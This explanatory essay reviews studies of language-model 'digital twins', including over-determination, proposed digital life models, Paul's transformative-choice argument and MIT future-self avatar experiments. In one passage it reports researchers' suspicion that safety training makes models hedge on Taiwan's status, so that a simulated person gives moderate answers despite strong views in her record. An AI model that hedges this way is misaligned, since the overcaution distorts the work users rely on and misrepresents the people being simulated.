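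When a simulation is given a longer description of a person, it can still return the average answer of a narrower group instead of that person's own answer. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, simulated 14,000 people from 28 countries in the European Social Survey. Each simulation received facts about one respondent, including that person's answers about their values, and then answered 15 questions on subjects such as trust, immigration and religion. They used the human data to estimate the typical answer of people with the same profile.

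The simulated answers correlated with this typical answer at 0.59 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.55 for GPT-5-mini, while the real people's answers correlated with it at only 0.44. The simulated answers correlated with those of the actual person at 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini. Real people who share a profile still disagree a good deal, while the models' answers stay close to the one that best fits the description.

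Suchecki and Florès call this over-determination, because the profile determines simulated answers much more strongly than real ones. They found that variation due to the profile was 2.4 to 3.2 times as large in the simulated answers as in the human ones. Generating new answers for the same profile didn't restore the missing variety. The differences between runs amounted to only 12% of the variation that the profile leaves unexplained among real people.

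Values accounted for more than half of the predictable part of Gemini's answers and about seven tenths of GPT-5-mini's, compared with roughly a third of the predictable part of people's own answers. So if our woman says that tradition is important to her, a simulation may infer her opinions on religion and immigration too confidently, since many people who say the same thing hold some opinions that don't fit. However, these simulations worked from a list of attributes, and people might have mentioned such exceptions in an interview.

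Weaker models with less information about a person can return the average answer for that person's whole country. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, used two small open models to simulate people from 30 countries on 42 questions. When the models were given only a respondent's gender, age and year of birth, the simulated country averages had no useful relation to the real ones. Adding the country's name raised the typical correlation from −0.03 to 0.52, but further details about the respondent brought no consistent improvement. Whatever details the models were given, the simulations barely distinguished individuals within a country. Averaging the real survey results of neighbouring countries, without a language model, came closer to each country's actual level than the simulations did.

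Simulations that return the average answer are least accurate for people who are far from the average. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave models the Facebook posts of 125 people and had them complete a 60-item personality questionnaire as each person. On openness, scored from 1 to 5, GPT-4's average error was 0.50, but it was about 0.2 for the quarter of people who were most open and about 1.1 for the quarter who were least open. Most of the 125 people scored high, so a model could achieve a low average error by assuming that everybody did. Two smaller models achieved an average error of 0.47 without seeing any posts.

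The models in that study are old, and the posts averaged fewer than 900 words per person, so it provides little evidence about what a current model could do with a two-hour interview. But it does show why a low average error should not reassure someone who knows she is unusual.

### The reply from richer records

In their 2026 revision, Park and colleagues responded to Peng and colleagues. They repeated two of the tests on their own participants, whose records combined the two-hour interview with survey answers.

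One test checks whether a simulation's answers are closer to those of the person it represents or to those of a generic simulation given no personal information. For 200 participants, simulations given only demographic facts matched the generic one on 75% of survey questions and the real person on 61%, much as the sceptics would predict. Simulations given the person's interview and survey answers matched the generic one on 64% and the person on 73%. The participants matched their own earlier answers on 80%. At least on these questions, the interview and survey answers made the simulations less generic and more like the person.

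The other test checks for stereotyping by comparing whether a simulation agrees more with the person it simulates or with a simulation built from that person's age, gender, race, ideology and party. Simulations built from a participant's short self-description agreed more with the demographic simulation, by 15.6 percentage points. Simulations built from the full record agreed more with the person, but by only 3.6 points, and in many cases the demographic answer was still the better match.

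Park and colleagues also measured eight distortions that earlier critics had found in simulated samples. For each, they calculated how much of the gap between demographic simulations and real people the full record closed. For example, the answers of demographic simulations had 70% of the spread of real people's answers, and those of full-record simulations had 87%, so the full record closed 17 points of the 30-point gap, or 57%. The table gives five of the eight results.

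| Distortion | Demographics | Interview and survey | Real people | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers, relative to people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 | 57% |
| Error in the average answer, in standard deviations | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 50% |
| Average correlation between two questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 60% |
| Share of all variation that lies along one dimension | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 64% |
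| Correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 60% |

The last three rows cover ways in which simulated people are too predictable. In the demographic simulations, a person's position on a single left-to-right scale predicted much of what they thought. Real people's views are harder to predict from that scale, and the full record made the simulations' views harder to predict too. Across all eight distortions, the record closed a median of 53.5% of the gap. It did not reduce the simulations' tendency to make overly rational choices in economic games, and they still inflated the effects of experiments.

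These improvements help anyone who wants a realistic sample, but most of them don't show that a twin resembles the person it simulates. If you reassigned each participant's full set of simulated answers to another participant, the spread, averages and correlations between questions would stay the same. The 73% and 64% are better evidence against the sceptics, because swapping the answers would eliminate that result.

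### Why a record helps in one study and hardly at all in another

Much of the disagreement probably comes from whether the test questions covered the same subjects as the information about each person. Park and colleagues predicted answers to the General Social Survey from a wide-ranging interview and from answers to other questions in the same survey. They suggest that surveys may be good at predicting attitudes because the questions used for prediction resemble the ones being predicted. Peng and colleagues' participants had described their personalities and solved reasoning puzzles, but the new studies covered topics such as targeted advertising and creative ideas. Kinzinger and Hartmann, like Park and colleagues, took test questions from the same survey as the record, in their case a household survey. Their best correlation across people was about three times the figure for the 19 studies.

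Park and colleagues acknowledge that a rich record would not be worth collecting if, for instance, the interview were about fashion and the task about exercise. In our example, the woman's interview would cover her work and family, so on those subjects her twin might perform more like theirs than like the twins in the 19 studies.

The choice of model may also have contributed. Replacing GPT-4o with Claude Opus 5.5 clearly improved Park and colleagues' simulations, but Peng and colleagues saw no improvement when they replaced GPT-4.1 with several newer models. A stronger model may make better use of relevant information when the record contains some, which would reconcile these results. But the two studies differed in their participants, records and questions as well as their models, so comparing them can't show whether this explanation is right.

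Even within one survey, some questions are much harder to predict than others. Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, used a Taiwanese election survey of 1,206 people. They gave models five demographic facts about each person and 28 of that person's answers, then had the models predict the person's answers to 14 other questions on related subjects. The prompt also included the overall distribution of answers to each test question, so the models already had the average answer.

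The best model chose the exact answer 52.1% of the time. Always giving the most common answer scored 46.6%, and a random forest trained on about 960 other respondents scored 58.3%. With 28 personal answers, the model therefore closed a little under half of the gap between those two scores.

The three models averaged 67% accuracy on which party would best improve welfare, and 23% on whether Taiwan should move towards independence or unification. The second question had eleven options, which makes exact matches harder, but the random forest still got 56% on it. Ku and colleagues suspect that safety training makes the models hedge on this sensitive subject. If so, a twin could give a moderate answer for someone with strong views even when her record contains enough to predict those views.

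### Fine-tuning on other people's answers

The two sides report opposite results on whether fine-tuning helps with this problem. It plausibly could, because a model could learn from real data how people's answers relate to one another. Park and colleagues' fine-tuned model made more exact matches than the original and closed a median of 69.3% of the distortion gaps. Both fine-tuned models that Ahn and colleagues examined were worse than the originals at recovering question-specific differences. The recovered share of the variation in deviations fell from 4.3 to 1.7 percentage points in the 19 studies and from 5.7 to 0.5 in Twin-2K-500.

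The two papers used different training data and targets. Park and colleagues trained their model on other participants' records and those participants' answers to the test questions, then had it predict how new people would answer the same questions. For the 19 studies, Peng and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on earlier answers from the same participants whose responses it would predict, then tested it on studies that were not in its training data.

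Results from SocSci210 suggest that this difference matters. Its creators fine-tuned a model on 170 of the 210 experiments. With the simpler of their two training methods, the model's predictions accounted for 7.6% of the variation in deviations in those 170 experiments but only 0.7% in the 40 it had not seen. Predictions from a general model without this training accounted for 1.5% and 1.8%, respectively. Fine-tuning appears to teach a model a lot about particular questions but much less that it can apply to others.

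The fine-tuned model that Toubia and colleagues made for Twin-2K-500 fits this explanation less well, because they also tested it on people outside its training data. But they trained it only lightly, on 500 participants, which may not have been enough.

The measures differ too. Park and colleagues count exact matches, and a model can get more of those simply by learning the usual answer to each question. That can't explain all of the improvement, because the same training with demographic facts alone led to a much lower score. But the count doesn't show how much of the improvement came from learning the usual answers rather than learning to interpret a person's record. Ahn and colleagues remove the usual answer before scoring.

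Their analysis also shows that fine-tuning can make a sample look more human while making the twins worse. After fine-tuning, the typical spread of the simulated answers in the 19 studies rose from 63% to 93% of the human spread. The model produced high and low answers about as often as people do, but it assigned them to the wrong people more often than before.

Some developers fine-tune models to predict the answers of groups rather than individuals. Imam (2026), in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, trained a model on more than 12 million published results from about 40 countries, each showing how one group answered one question, and used no interviews or individual records. The model starts from a reference, usually the national result, and predicts how a group such as an age band or a region will differ from it.

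On surveys similar to those in its training, Imam's model correctly predicted the direction of 84.3% of group differences. A statistical model based on demographics got 76.8%, and two recent Claude models got 82.9% and 80.9%. On new questions, the Claude models were more accurate. Imam founded the company that is developing the simulator commercially. The company has released neither the model nor the training data, so outsiders can't reproduce the results exactly. Our woman could use such a system to estimate how people of her age and education in her country tend to answer, but every other woman in that group would get the same estimate.

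## The proposal to simulate a life before it is lived, and the objection to it

The simulations described so far answer as a person would answer now. In *Digital Life Models and Transformative Choices*, Register, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) propose also simulating the years after a major decision, so that people can compare the lives open to them before choosing one. They call such a system a digital life model. Nobody has built one, and Register and colleagues don't offer a technical plan. They claim a working version could make choices like our prospective mother's better informed, more rational and truer to the chooser's own values.

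### What a digital life model would contain

To build a digital life model, Register and colleagues would start with a person's digital twin and place it in a world model, a structured description of the circumstances in which the person's life will unfold. Part of this description is general and covers how institutions work, how people tend to behave and how values tend to change after certain experiences. The person supplies the rest. Our prospective mother would describe her home, her relationship, her realistic career options and the services available where she lives.

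A forecasting program would then run the twin through this world many times. The twin would change in response to simulated events, and its decisions would affect the simulated world. Register and colleagues suggest a Monte Carlo method, which repeats a simulation with different chance events and counts how often each result occurs. They compare it to LifePaths, a Statistics Canada program that follows thousands of invented people through education, work, marriage and illness to help forecast what will happen to a population. A digital life model would instead simulate one real person, potentially hundreds of times.

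The program would group the hundreds of biographies by similarity and show the woman a few, each with a rough likelihood and an account written as if by the person she would be in that life. In one, she might be back at work full-time and as ambitious as ever, while in another she might have gone part-time and no longer mind it. Each account would describe how she judges that life by the values she has by then, and how it relates to the values she has now.

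According to Register and colleagues, she can't get this from existing sources. Statistics describe the average parent, and friends describe their own lives. She can imagine her own future, but her mood can distort what she imagines. Register and colleagues also think that a story told from the inside, with comparisons to things she has already lived through, could help her imagine a future more than a table of figures would.

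They add that a forecast can be accurate without being certain. Forecasts of a 70% chance of rain are accurate if it rains on about 70% of the days that get them. The comparison is fair, but this test is easy to pass without any information about the individual. If 30% of new mothers stop caring much about their careers, a program that gives every new mother a 30% chance of doing so will pass, even though its forecasts don't show how any of them differs from the rest.

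### How a simulated life would run

*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) presents the best-known design for a simulation that unfolds over time. Its lead author, Joon Sung Park, also led the interview study of 1,052 people. The simulation was a small virtual town with 25 inhabitants. Each inhabitant started with a one-paragraph description of their job and relationships, and ChatGPT generated what they did and said.

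The program recorded each agent's experiences in ordinary language in a list called the memory stream. This list soon grew too long for the prompt, so the program picked out the memories most recent, important and relevant to the current situation. The model also periodically drew broader conclusions from an agent's memories, a step called reflection, and wrote plans for the agent's day. The program added these conclusions and plans to the memory stream, where they could influence later behaviour. When the researchers specified that one agent wanted to throw a Valentine's Day party, the agents spread invitations over the next two simulated days, asked each other out and turned up together at the right time.

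A digital life model could take the woman through her first years as a mother in much the same way:

1. The program stores her interview, survey answers and circumstances as the agent's first memories. She rates ambition at 8.
2. The world model generates an event. When the baby is seven months old, for example, her employer offers her a better job that involves a lot of travel.
3. The language model writes her response. She turns the job down and is surprised at how little it bothers her. The program stores the event and the response as memories.
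4. After several such events, the model reads the memories and concludes that she now minds missing bedtime more than missing a promotion. The program stores this conclusion too.
5. At the end of each simulated year, the program asks the agent to rate ambition again. After five years, the answer is 5.

The program would then start over and generate a different series of events. After several hundred runs, the final ratings would form the forecast.

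But nothing has happened to the woman herself. The language model wrote her refusal, her surprise and the conclusion about bedtime, relying largely on what its training text contains about mothers. If that text exaggerates how often mothers lose interest in work, most of the runs will too. Repeating the simulation reduces the influence of chance but doesn't correct an error that every run shares. Suchecki and Florès found that simulated answers follow a person's profile much more closely than real answers do, so several hundred simulated futures could also vary less than the real futures of as many similar women.

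Park and colleagues tested whether their agents were believable, but they could not test whether the agents were accurate, because the characters were invented. The agents' most common errors were failing to retrieve a relevant memory, embellishing a memory with made-up details, and speaking or behaving too formally. Current models can read much longer prompts than ChatGPT could in 2023, which should make missed memories less of a problem. Invented details could cause more errors in a long simulation, because a quarrel that the model makes up in the first year could affect everything that follows. A five-year simulation would be about 900 times as long as the two days that the researchers simulated.

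### What its authors concede

Register and colleagues cite several studies of personalised models as evidence that their idea is feasible. One is Park's interview study, for which they give the original 85% figure that the 2026 revision has replaced. In others, researchers predicted survey answers from 60 pieces of conversation, treatment preferences from common personal data, and personality scores from short diaries. None of these studies tested whether a model can predict how someone will change.

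Register and colleagues accept that this may be impossible. They say the forecasts will be unreliable if models can't learn to predict psychological change, and they single out how values change in response to new experiences as a serious difficulty. They also concede that a vivid description may not capture what an experience feels like.

Even a very good model could be wrong for other reasons. Small differences in someone's circumstances can have large effects years later, and some causes of change may not appear in any record, such as a neurological condition that leads to schizophrenia in adulthood. The forecast itself may also change what happens. If the woman learns that she'll probably lose interest in her job, she might accept this as inevitable or stay in the job to prove the forecast wrong.

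Register and colleagues are especially cautious about forecasts for choosing a partner, because the outcome depends on two people, each with their own values. They recommend starting with careers and education, where the data are better and the risks easier to manage. They still count parenthood among the choices best suited to their proposal, because researchers have plenty of data about parents. But how parenthood turns out also depends on the child, who doesn't exist when the woman records her interview.

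They warn that a fluent story can make a poor forecast convincing, and that a company could use such stories to steer people towards choices that benefit the company. Training text also tends to favour conventional lives, so a model might make a steady career and a family seem more natural than the alternatives.

### Moral advisers and patients who cannot answer

Sebastian Porsdam Mann, Julian Savulescu and Brian Earp, three of the proposal's authors, have also helped develop two related ideas that involve less prediction of how a person would change.

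In *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*, Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) propose a moral adviser called iSAGE. Developers would fine-tune a language model on material the user selects, such as private reflections, social media posts, questionnaires and conversations about moral dilemmas, perhaps along with records of behaviour. Giubilini and colleagues object that earlier designs treat a person's values as fixed. They think people often discover what they value by looking at what they have done, and that their choices also shape their values over time. iSAGE would therefore infer a person's values from past and present data and track them as they change.

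This could be useful to our prospective mother before she decides. If she has turned down promotions despite rating ambition at 8, the adviser could point out the mismatch. But it could detect a change in her values only from evidence that the change has begun, and it would have no such evidence before a birth. Two years after the birth, it could help her notice that her priorities have changed.

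The other idea is for patients who have lost the capacity to make medical decisions. Doctors usually ask relatives to decide as the patient would have, but relatives often guess wrong and find the responsibility very stressful. Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor, which would use surveys to estimate what people demographically similar to the patient tend to want. Critics objected that this would not respect the patient as an individual. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues defend a personalised version that would use a language model fine-tuned on the patient's own writings and other personal data.

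They have not yet completed a prototype, but other researchers have built a similar system with different machine-learning methods. Its developers report up to 70.6% accuracy, which is similar to or better than typical estimates for human surrogates. Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, who had earlier criticised the personalised predictor, were among the developers.

Patients may have written the emails or diaries that the model learns from before they had any experience of their current condition. Someone can write for decades without knowing what it's like to depend on a ventilator. The predictor avoids part of this difficulty because it aims to reproduce what the patient would have wanted when last able to decide, not what they want after falling ill. But that earlier preference may have come from a poor guess about life in that condition.

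Researchers also can't easily check the predictions. Earp and colleagues point out that an incapacitated patient can't say what they wanted and may have left no record of it. Patients who die can never confirm the decision, and those who recover may have changed too much for their answer to reflect what they would have said before. Earp and colleagues would therefore test the predictor mainly on people who can still decide, by comparing its predictions with what those people say about imagined illnesses. Where possible, they would also question people shortly before they lose capacity and again after they recover. Those interviews could provide evidence about change, though illness might prevent many people from answering again.

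### What a person cannot know beforehand

L. A. Paul's argument about life-changing choices predates all three proposals, and it is the main philosophical reason to doubt that a simulated life could settle such a choice. It starts from the standard theory of rational choice, which tells people to choose the option with the highest expected value:

expected value of an option = Σ (probability of an outcome × value of that outcome), summed over all outcomes

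Our prospective mother can fill this in roughly for staying childless, since she knows what her present life is like. For having a child, she might be able to estimate the probabilities, say 0.9 for a healthy child and 0.1 for a seriously ill one. But she still lacks the values:

expected value of having a child = (0.9 × ?) + (0.1 × ?)

The missing figures include what Paul calls subjective value, the value of living through an outcome. Villiger (2026) explains in *AI-assisted rational decision-making* that Paul thinks people can usually learn the subjective value of an unfamiliar kind of experience only by having it. Better medical statistics would improve the 0.9 and the 0.1 but would not replace the question marks. Paul accepts that people can choose rationally with rough estimates, but she thinks the woman has no basis for even a rough estimate of what this life would be worth to her.

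She can't tell whether having a child or staying childless has the higher expected value, so the theory gives her no more reason to choose one than the other.

Paul's second difficulty would remain even if somebody could fill in the question marks. Parenthood may change the values by which the woman judges her life. As a mother, she may care about things that mean little to her now. Standard decision theory doesn't specify how much weight to give her present values relative to her future ones.

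Paul also wants such a choice to be authentic, meaning that the person acts on reasons whose importance she can grasp from her own point of view. The woman could choose the best option by following a perfectly accurate forecast and still not understand why that life would be good. Paul describes two kinds of alienation that can result. In epistemic alienation, the values behind the decision are not the person's own. In metaphysical alienation, she is cut off from the person she would become.

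Paul's argument is a problem for digital twins because the woman has to supply her record before she has a child. If living with a child teaches her something that no description could, she can't include it in her interview. The record might still contain clues to how she will change, just as a blood test can sometimes predict a patient's reaction to a drug even though the patient doesn't know what the reaction will feel like. The argument therefore doesn't rule out an accurate forecast of her future answers. But the forecast would have to rely on links between facts in her record and what later happened to other people, and the record might not contain the facts that matter most.

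### What other parents can tell her

Several philosophers think that Paul exaggerates the woman's ignorance, because she can ask parents what having a child was like. Their testimony could give her rough estimates in place of unknowns, especially if it comes from a friend who resembles her and knows her well. Such testimony doesn't fully answer Paul's objection, because her own experience may differ from her friend's, and she may not completely understand her friend's description.

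Statistics can correct for the chance that a person's few friends are unusually happy or unhappy. In an earlier paper, *Rational transformative decision-making* (2023), Villiger describes two analyses of long-running surveys. In Britain, women's life satisfaction rose for about a year up to and including the birth of a child, but men's did not. By the time the child was two, both were less satisfied than before, and they remained so for at least five years. The pattern in Germany was similar, except that satisfaction rose for both sexes in the year before the birth. These results count against the idea that people always return to their usual level of happiness after a major event.

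Someone who accepts such evidence can treat the unknown value as one more uncertainty. Suppose the woman learns that 60% of mothers like her come to value their new life at 8 on her own scale, and 40% at 4. The expected value of having a child is (0.6 × 8) + (0.4 × 4) = 6.4. If she values staying childless at 6, having a child has the higher expected value. She can apply the standard theory even though she still doesn't know what motherhood is like.

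The difficult part is expressing other people's values on her scale. Villiger, drawing on work by the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs, points out that the numbers decision theory uses to represent values have no natural zero or unit. Temperature scales are similar, since 40 degrees is hot in Celsius and cold in Fahrenheit. We can convert between them because we know two points on both scales, such as the freezing and boiling points of water. We don't seem to have two such points for comparing how much people value their lives.

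Surveys avoid this problem by using ratings such as "rather liked" or "extremely liked", but these ratings introduce other problems. People may understand the words differently, and the steps between the ratings may not be equal. Someone can also value a life for reasons other than how much they like it. Parents whose life satisfaction fell, for example, could still think that having their child was the most important thing they ever did.

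Testimony and statistics therefore help with the missing probabilities and values, though neither makes the values her own in Paul's sense. They also do not show how well an average describes one person.

### How much the average leaves out

A forecaster needs both the mean change and the spread of individual changes around it to find out how much knowing the average shift would help one woman. *An exploratory analysis of changes in work values among nurses* (Hara, Nakagawa and Omori, 2026) reports both for 199 Japanese nurses who had gone back to work after having their first child.

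Hara and colleagues surveyed the nurses once, in 2023, when their first child was six or younger, rather than following them over time as a panel study would. The nurses rated how much various aspects of work mattered to them now, and then how much they remembered each one mattering before their first pregnancy. The results therefore depend on how accurate the nurses' memories were, but they are enough to work through the equation for change.

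One scale, scored from 3 to 15, measured how much the nurses valued prestige, meaning status, recognition and influence over others. The mean fell by 0.48, from 9.38 before pregnancy to 8.90 at the time of the survey. The standard deviation of the individual changes was 2.21, more than four times the size of the average change.

Imagine three nurses who all scored 10 before pregnancy. The first has a personal shift of zero, and the other two differ from the average by one standard deviation in opposite directions:

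- 10 − 0.48 + 0 = 9.52
- 10 − 0.48 − 2.21 = 7.31
- 10 − 0.48 + 2.21 = 11.73

A forecaster who knows only the starting score and the average shift would predict 9.52 for all three. This is right for the first nurse, but the second now cares much less about prestige than predicted, and the third cares more than she did before she had a child. The real changes ranged more widely, from a fall of 7 to a rise of 10.

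The reported figures also let us compare several ways of predicting a nurse's present score. The table gives the typical error of each, measured as the square root of the average squared error.

| Prediction of the present score | Typical error |
|---|---|
| The present mean, 8.90, for everyone | 3.06 |
| Her own earlier score, with no change | 2.26 |
| Her own earlier score, minus 0.48 | 2.21 |

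Knowing a nurse's starting score reduces the typical error by 0.80. Adding the average shift reduces it by another 0.05, or about 2%. Very high scores tend to fall and very low ones tend to rise, and a forecaster who allowed for this could reduce the error to about 2.06. Nearly all the remaining error comes from each nurse's personal shift and from error in the ratings.

Some of the spread is certainly measurement error, which accounts for roughly a quarter of the variance in the changes, judging by how consistently the nurses answered the three questions on the scale. Without it, the standard deviation would be about 1.9, still far larger than the average shift. Faulty memories may account for more of the spread, or may hide real changes if nurses assumed they had always felt as they do now. The sample also leaves out mothers who never returned to nursing, some of whom may have changed the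 most.

Hara and colleagues also can't separate the effect of motherhood from that of age, because they had no comparison group. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* (2024), which uses 11 years of data, reports that people who joined the panel before their fifties moved towards more socially focused values over time.

An average shift can also be close to zero when individuals change a lot in opposite directions. On another of Hara and colleagues' scales, which covers pay and job security, the average shift was −0.06, too small to distinguish from no change. Individual changes, however, ranged from −8 to +8, with a standard deviation of 2.48.

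The same caution applies to panel studies. *Does having children increase environmental concern?* (Milfont, Poortinga and Sibley, 2020) used seven years of a New Zealand survey that recorded 1,522 births. Parents' average belief in climate change and average willingness to make sacrifices for the environment did not change significantly after a birth. This is better evidence about the average than the nurses' recollections, because many participants answered both before and after the birth. But individual parents may still have changed, with increases in some offsetting decreases in others.

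### Whether personal data can supply the rest

A digital life model is meant to predict the personal shift, and there is some reason to think this shift is not pure chance, because studies have related changes in values to facts that a twin's record would contain. Hara and colleagues found that changes in the nurses' work values were related to their education, employment status, and support from family and others. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (2023) describes a study by Bardi and colleagues, who measured the values of English police trainees before training and nine months after. Trainees who already considered certain values important were more likely to develop those values further.

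They would have to be very informative to produce a precise forecast. If a record accounted for half of the variance in the nurses' personal shifts, the typical error would fall from 2.21 to 2.21 × √0.5, or 1.56, which is still more than three times the average shift. Half is probably optimistic, since language models in Ahn and colleagues' analysis recovered only about a tenth of the stable, question-specific differences in people's present answers.

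Villiger objects that the necessary data don't exist, so even an ideal AI system that drew the right conclusions from all existing data couldn't make the prediction. A system might record how often the woman watches videos of babies, but it could use this to predict how she'd value parenthood only if it also had data showing that people who watch more of these videos tend to value parenthood more. Her data would put her in a narrower group, but the prediction would still come from what happened to that group.

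The system could instead use patterns in her own past. For example, she may always have been happiest with the options she wrote about most warmly beforehand. This pattern is hers, but it comes from choices such as jobs and holidays. If parenthood is as unlike them as Paul believes, there's little reason to expect the pattern to hold. Villiger concludes that the prediction rests either on other people's values about parenthood or on the woman's values about something else.

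The dilemma is convincing as a point about authenticity but less so as an argument against accuracy, since every prediction about a new situation relies on some generalisation. Doctors also generalise when they use test results to place patients in narrower groups, and this often improves their predictions. Whether it would do the same for predictions about values depends on how much of a person's change in values the group can explain, which experiments would need to test. Villiger allows that the forecast could be accurate but argues that the woman would still be alienated from her future self.

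He considers whether she could reduce that distance by talking to a "digital twin plus parenthood", a copy of her twin that developers have altered to reflect the changes parenthood would bring. Register and colleagues hope that such a twin would give her something close to testimony from her future self. Villiger replies that the twin hasn't had a child either. He doubts that talking to it would help her more than talking to a real mother who was similar to her before giving birth. The twin could resemble her more closely than any other person does, but the real mother knows what having a child is like.

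### Choosing for changing selves

Even if all these problems were solved and the woman knew exactly how her values would change, she would still need to decide which of her selves' values should count. Richard Pettigrew addresses this part of Paul's argument in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). He proposes that people evaluate a possible life by weighting and combining the values of the different selves who would live it.

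Say that the woman's present self values a childless life at 7 and life with a child at 4. If she stays childless, her values won't change, so her later self will also put that life at 7. If she has a child, her later self will value life with the child at 9. Let w be the weight she gives to her present self, from 0 to 1:

value of staying childless = 7w + 7(1 − w) = 7

value of having a child = 4w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 5w

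With equal weights, having a child scores 6.5 and she should stay childless. If she gives her present self a weight of 0.3, having a child scores 7.5 and she should have the child. The two options are equal at a weight of 0.4. The facts about her future are the same whichever weight she uses, so she could not learn which one to use even from a perfect simulation. Villiger likewise says that how to weigh present against future preferences is a normative question on which philosophers still disagree.

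Pettigrew's method adds the step missing from standard decision theory, but it doesn't predict anyone's future values. It also requires the present and later selves' ratings to be on the same scale. This brings back the problem of comparing values between people, because a 9 from the later self may not mean the same as a 9 does now.

The weights matter even more when the person would currently reject the new values. Register and colleagues give the example of someone who knows that joining a cult would make her an enthusiastic member. If she gives her future self enough weight, joining will come out as the better choice. They also discuss Derek Parfit's story of a young Russian nobleman who plans to give away his land but expects to become more conservative as he gets older. He does not want to serve the interests of the man he expects to become.

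Register and colleagues suggest that people ask whether they can recognise the new values as a legitimate development of who they already are, or only as a break with it. Our prospective mother might accept becoming less ambitious if it came from caring more about her family, which already matters to her. She might feel differently if she expected to lose interest in her friends. Register and colleagues think that reading detailed accounts of these possible lives could help her tell the difference, even when it is uncertain how likely each one is.

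## The view that simulated future selves should prompt reflection, not predict

Some researchers build simulated future selves to help people work out what they want, without claiming to forecast their lives. They think talking to an invented older self can help much as writing a letter to your future self might. Our prospective mother could talk to a 64-year-old version of herself who had a child and to another who didn't, and the conversations could help her even if neither version accurately predicted her future.

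This approach avoids most of the difficulties of building a digital life model. It needs no data on how values change, and the weak correlations between digital twins and the people they simulate, reported in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*, don't count against it. But an invented future can still affect what people choose, so its makers are responsible for its influence even if they never claimed it was accurate.

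The main advocates work with the MIT Media Lab. In *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) call their future selves "simulations, not prophecies". They cite evidence that people are bad at predicting their own feelings, tending to overestimate how long a success or setback will affect them and to assume that their present state of mind will last. Imagining a particular future in detail can make its consequences easier to weigh, and a simulation could help people who struggle to imagine it.

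The philosopher Ruth Chang has another reason to think that forecasts aren't what people need most. Science News' *Struggling with a hard life choice?* describes her argument that in a truly hard choice, neither option is better. More information can't change that, so the person has to commit herself to one kind of life. If parenthood is such a choice for the woman in our example, she would still face it after reading a perfect forecast. Chang is developing a chatbot that will take users through hours of exercises, including one on how each option might turn out well or badly. Some users may find that they aren't ready to commit, and Chang thinks it can then be rational to wait.

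### How the older self gets its story

The method comes from *Future You* (Pataranutaporn, Winson and colleagues, 2024), an earlier experiment with 344 people aged 18 to 30. Those who tried the system first described their lives, including the people they loved, their turning points and their low points. They also described the career, finances and family life they wanted to have at 60.

The program put these answers into a template that introduced the user as a 60-year-old who was "successful" in the chosen career and could give "definitive advice and life lessons". GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, then expanded the answers into memories. For example, someone who hoped to teach biology in Boston got an older self who remembered helping a struggling student pass the course. The user chatted with this character for at least ten minutes, with an artificially aged photograph of their own face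 shown beside the chat.

Afterwards, users felt more connected to their future selves. Their average score rose by 0.42 on a 7-point scale, compared with 0.22 for people who only filled in the questionnaire and 0.06 for people who talked to an ordinary chatbot. They also became less anxious. But their scores for self-reflection and insight into themselves didn't change significantly, even though the MIT Media Lab says the project's primary goal is to support reflection. One short conversation may not be enough to change such scores.

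### An experiment with undecided people

Poonsiriwong and colleagues applied the method to real decisions. They recruited 192 Americans aged 18 to 28 who each had an important choice to make within a year. Each participant named two options, A and B, and said which they were leaning towards. Most of the choices were about education, careers, or moving house or country. Only six were mainly about relationships or family, so the study gives little direct evidence about choices like our woman's.

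Participants described the life they hoped to have in 30 years and uploaded a photograph and a voice recording. The system aged and animated the face, cloned the voice, and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write the older self's memories and hold a spoken conversation. Someone considering medicine might meet an older self in a lab coat, who would begin with "Hi, I'm you from 30 years in the future."

The researchers randomly divided the participants into five groups of 37 to 40 people. The control group thought about the decision in their usual way. Two groups each met one avatar, who had chosen either A or B. A fourth group met both. The fifth met both and a third avatar, who had taken an option C that the system invented. For someone who was torn between medicine and engineering but had mentioned a love of teaching, option C might be becoming a professor of bioengineering. Most conversations lasted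 seven to ten minutes in total.

| Avatars | Change in preferred option | With avatars | Control | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Moved to A | 18.4% | 8.1% | 0.068 |
| B | Moved to B | 15.4% | 5.3% | 0.054 |
| A and B | Moved to A or B | 34.2% | 10.8% | 0.015 |
| A, B and C | Chose a new option | 20.0% | 2.7% | 0.019 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the avatars had no effect. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the results for two and three avatars are statistically significant. The results for single avatars are not, although the paper's abstract calls the single-avatar effect significant.

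The single-avatar results may be even weaker. Seven of the 38 people in that group (18.4%) moved to A, compared with three of 37 in the control group. Applying the researchers' test to those counts gives a p-value of about 0.17 instead of the reported 0.068, though the same test reproduces their figures for the other two groups. They may have compared a different subset of participants. They also report the control group's rate of moving to B as 5.3% in one place and 2.7% in another, and only 2.7% fits their total of 10.8%.

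Eight of the 40 participants chose option C. The researchers consider this their most striking result and conclude that AI can show people paths they wouldn't have found alone. But they didn't offer the control group a third option, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the avatar from the effect of a good suggestion. A friend who suggested teaching might have done as well. Simon van Baal, a decision scientist quoted by Science News, adds that novelty can draw people to worse options, and he would have liked the control group to talk to a real person.

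Participants rated four aspects of the experience out of 7. They gave the highest score, 5.85, to the avatar's reasoned account of how its life had turned out, including its achievements. Its sense of meaning and purpose came next, at 5.70, but the difference was too small to be statistically reliable. Visual realism scored 5.33 and emotional content 5.01. A related experiment with 92 people also suggests that appearance matters little. In another paper called *Future You*, Albrecht, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) found that a text chat strengthened people's connection to their future selves about as much as a cloned voice or a talking face did.

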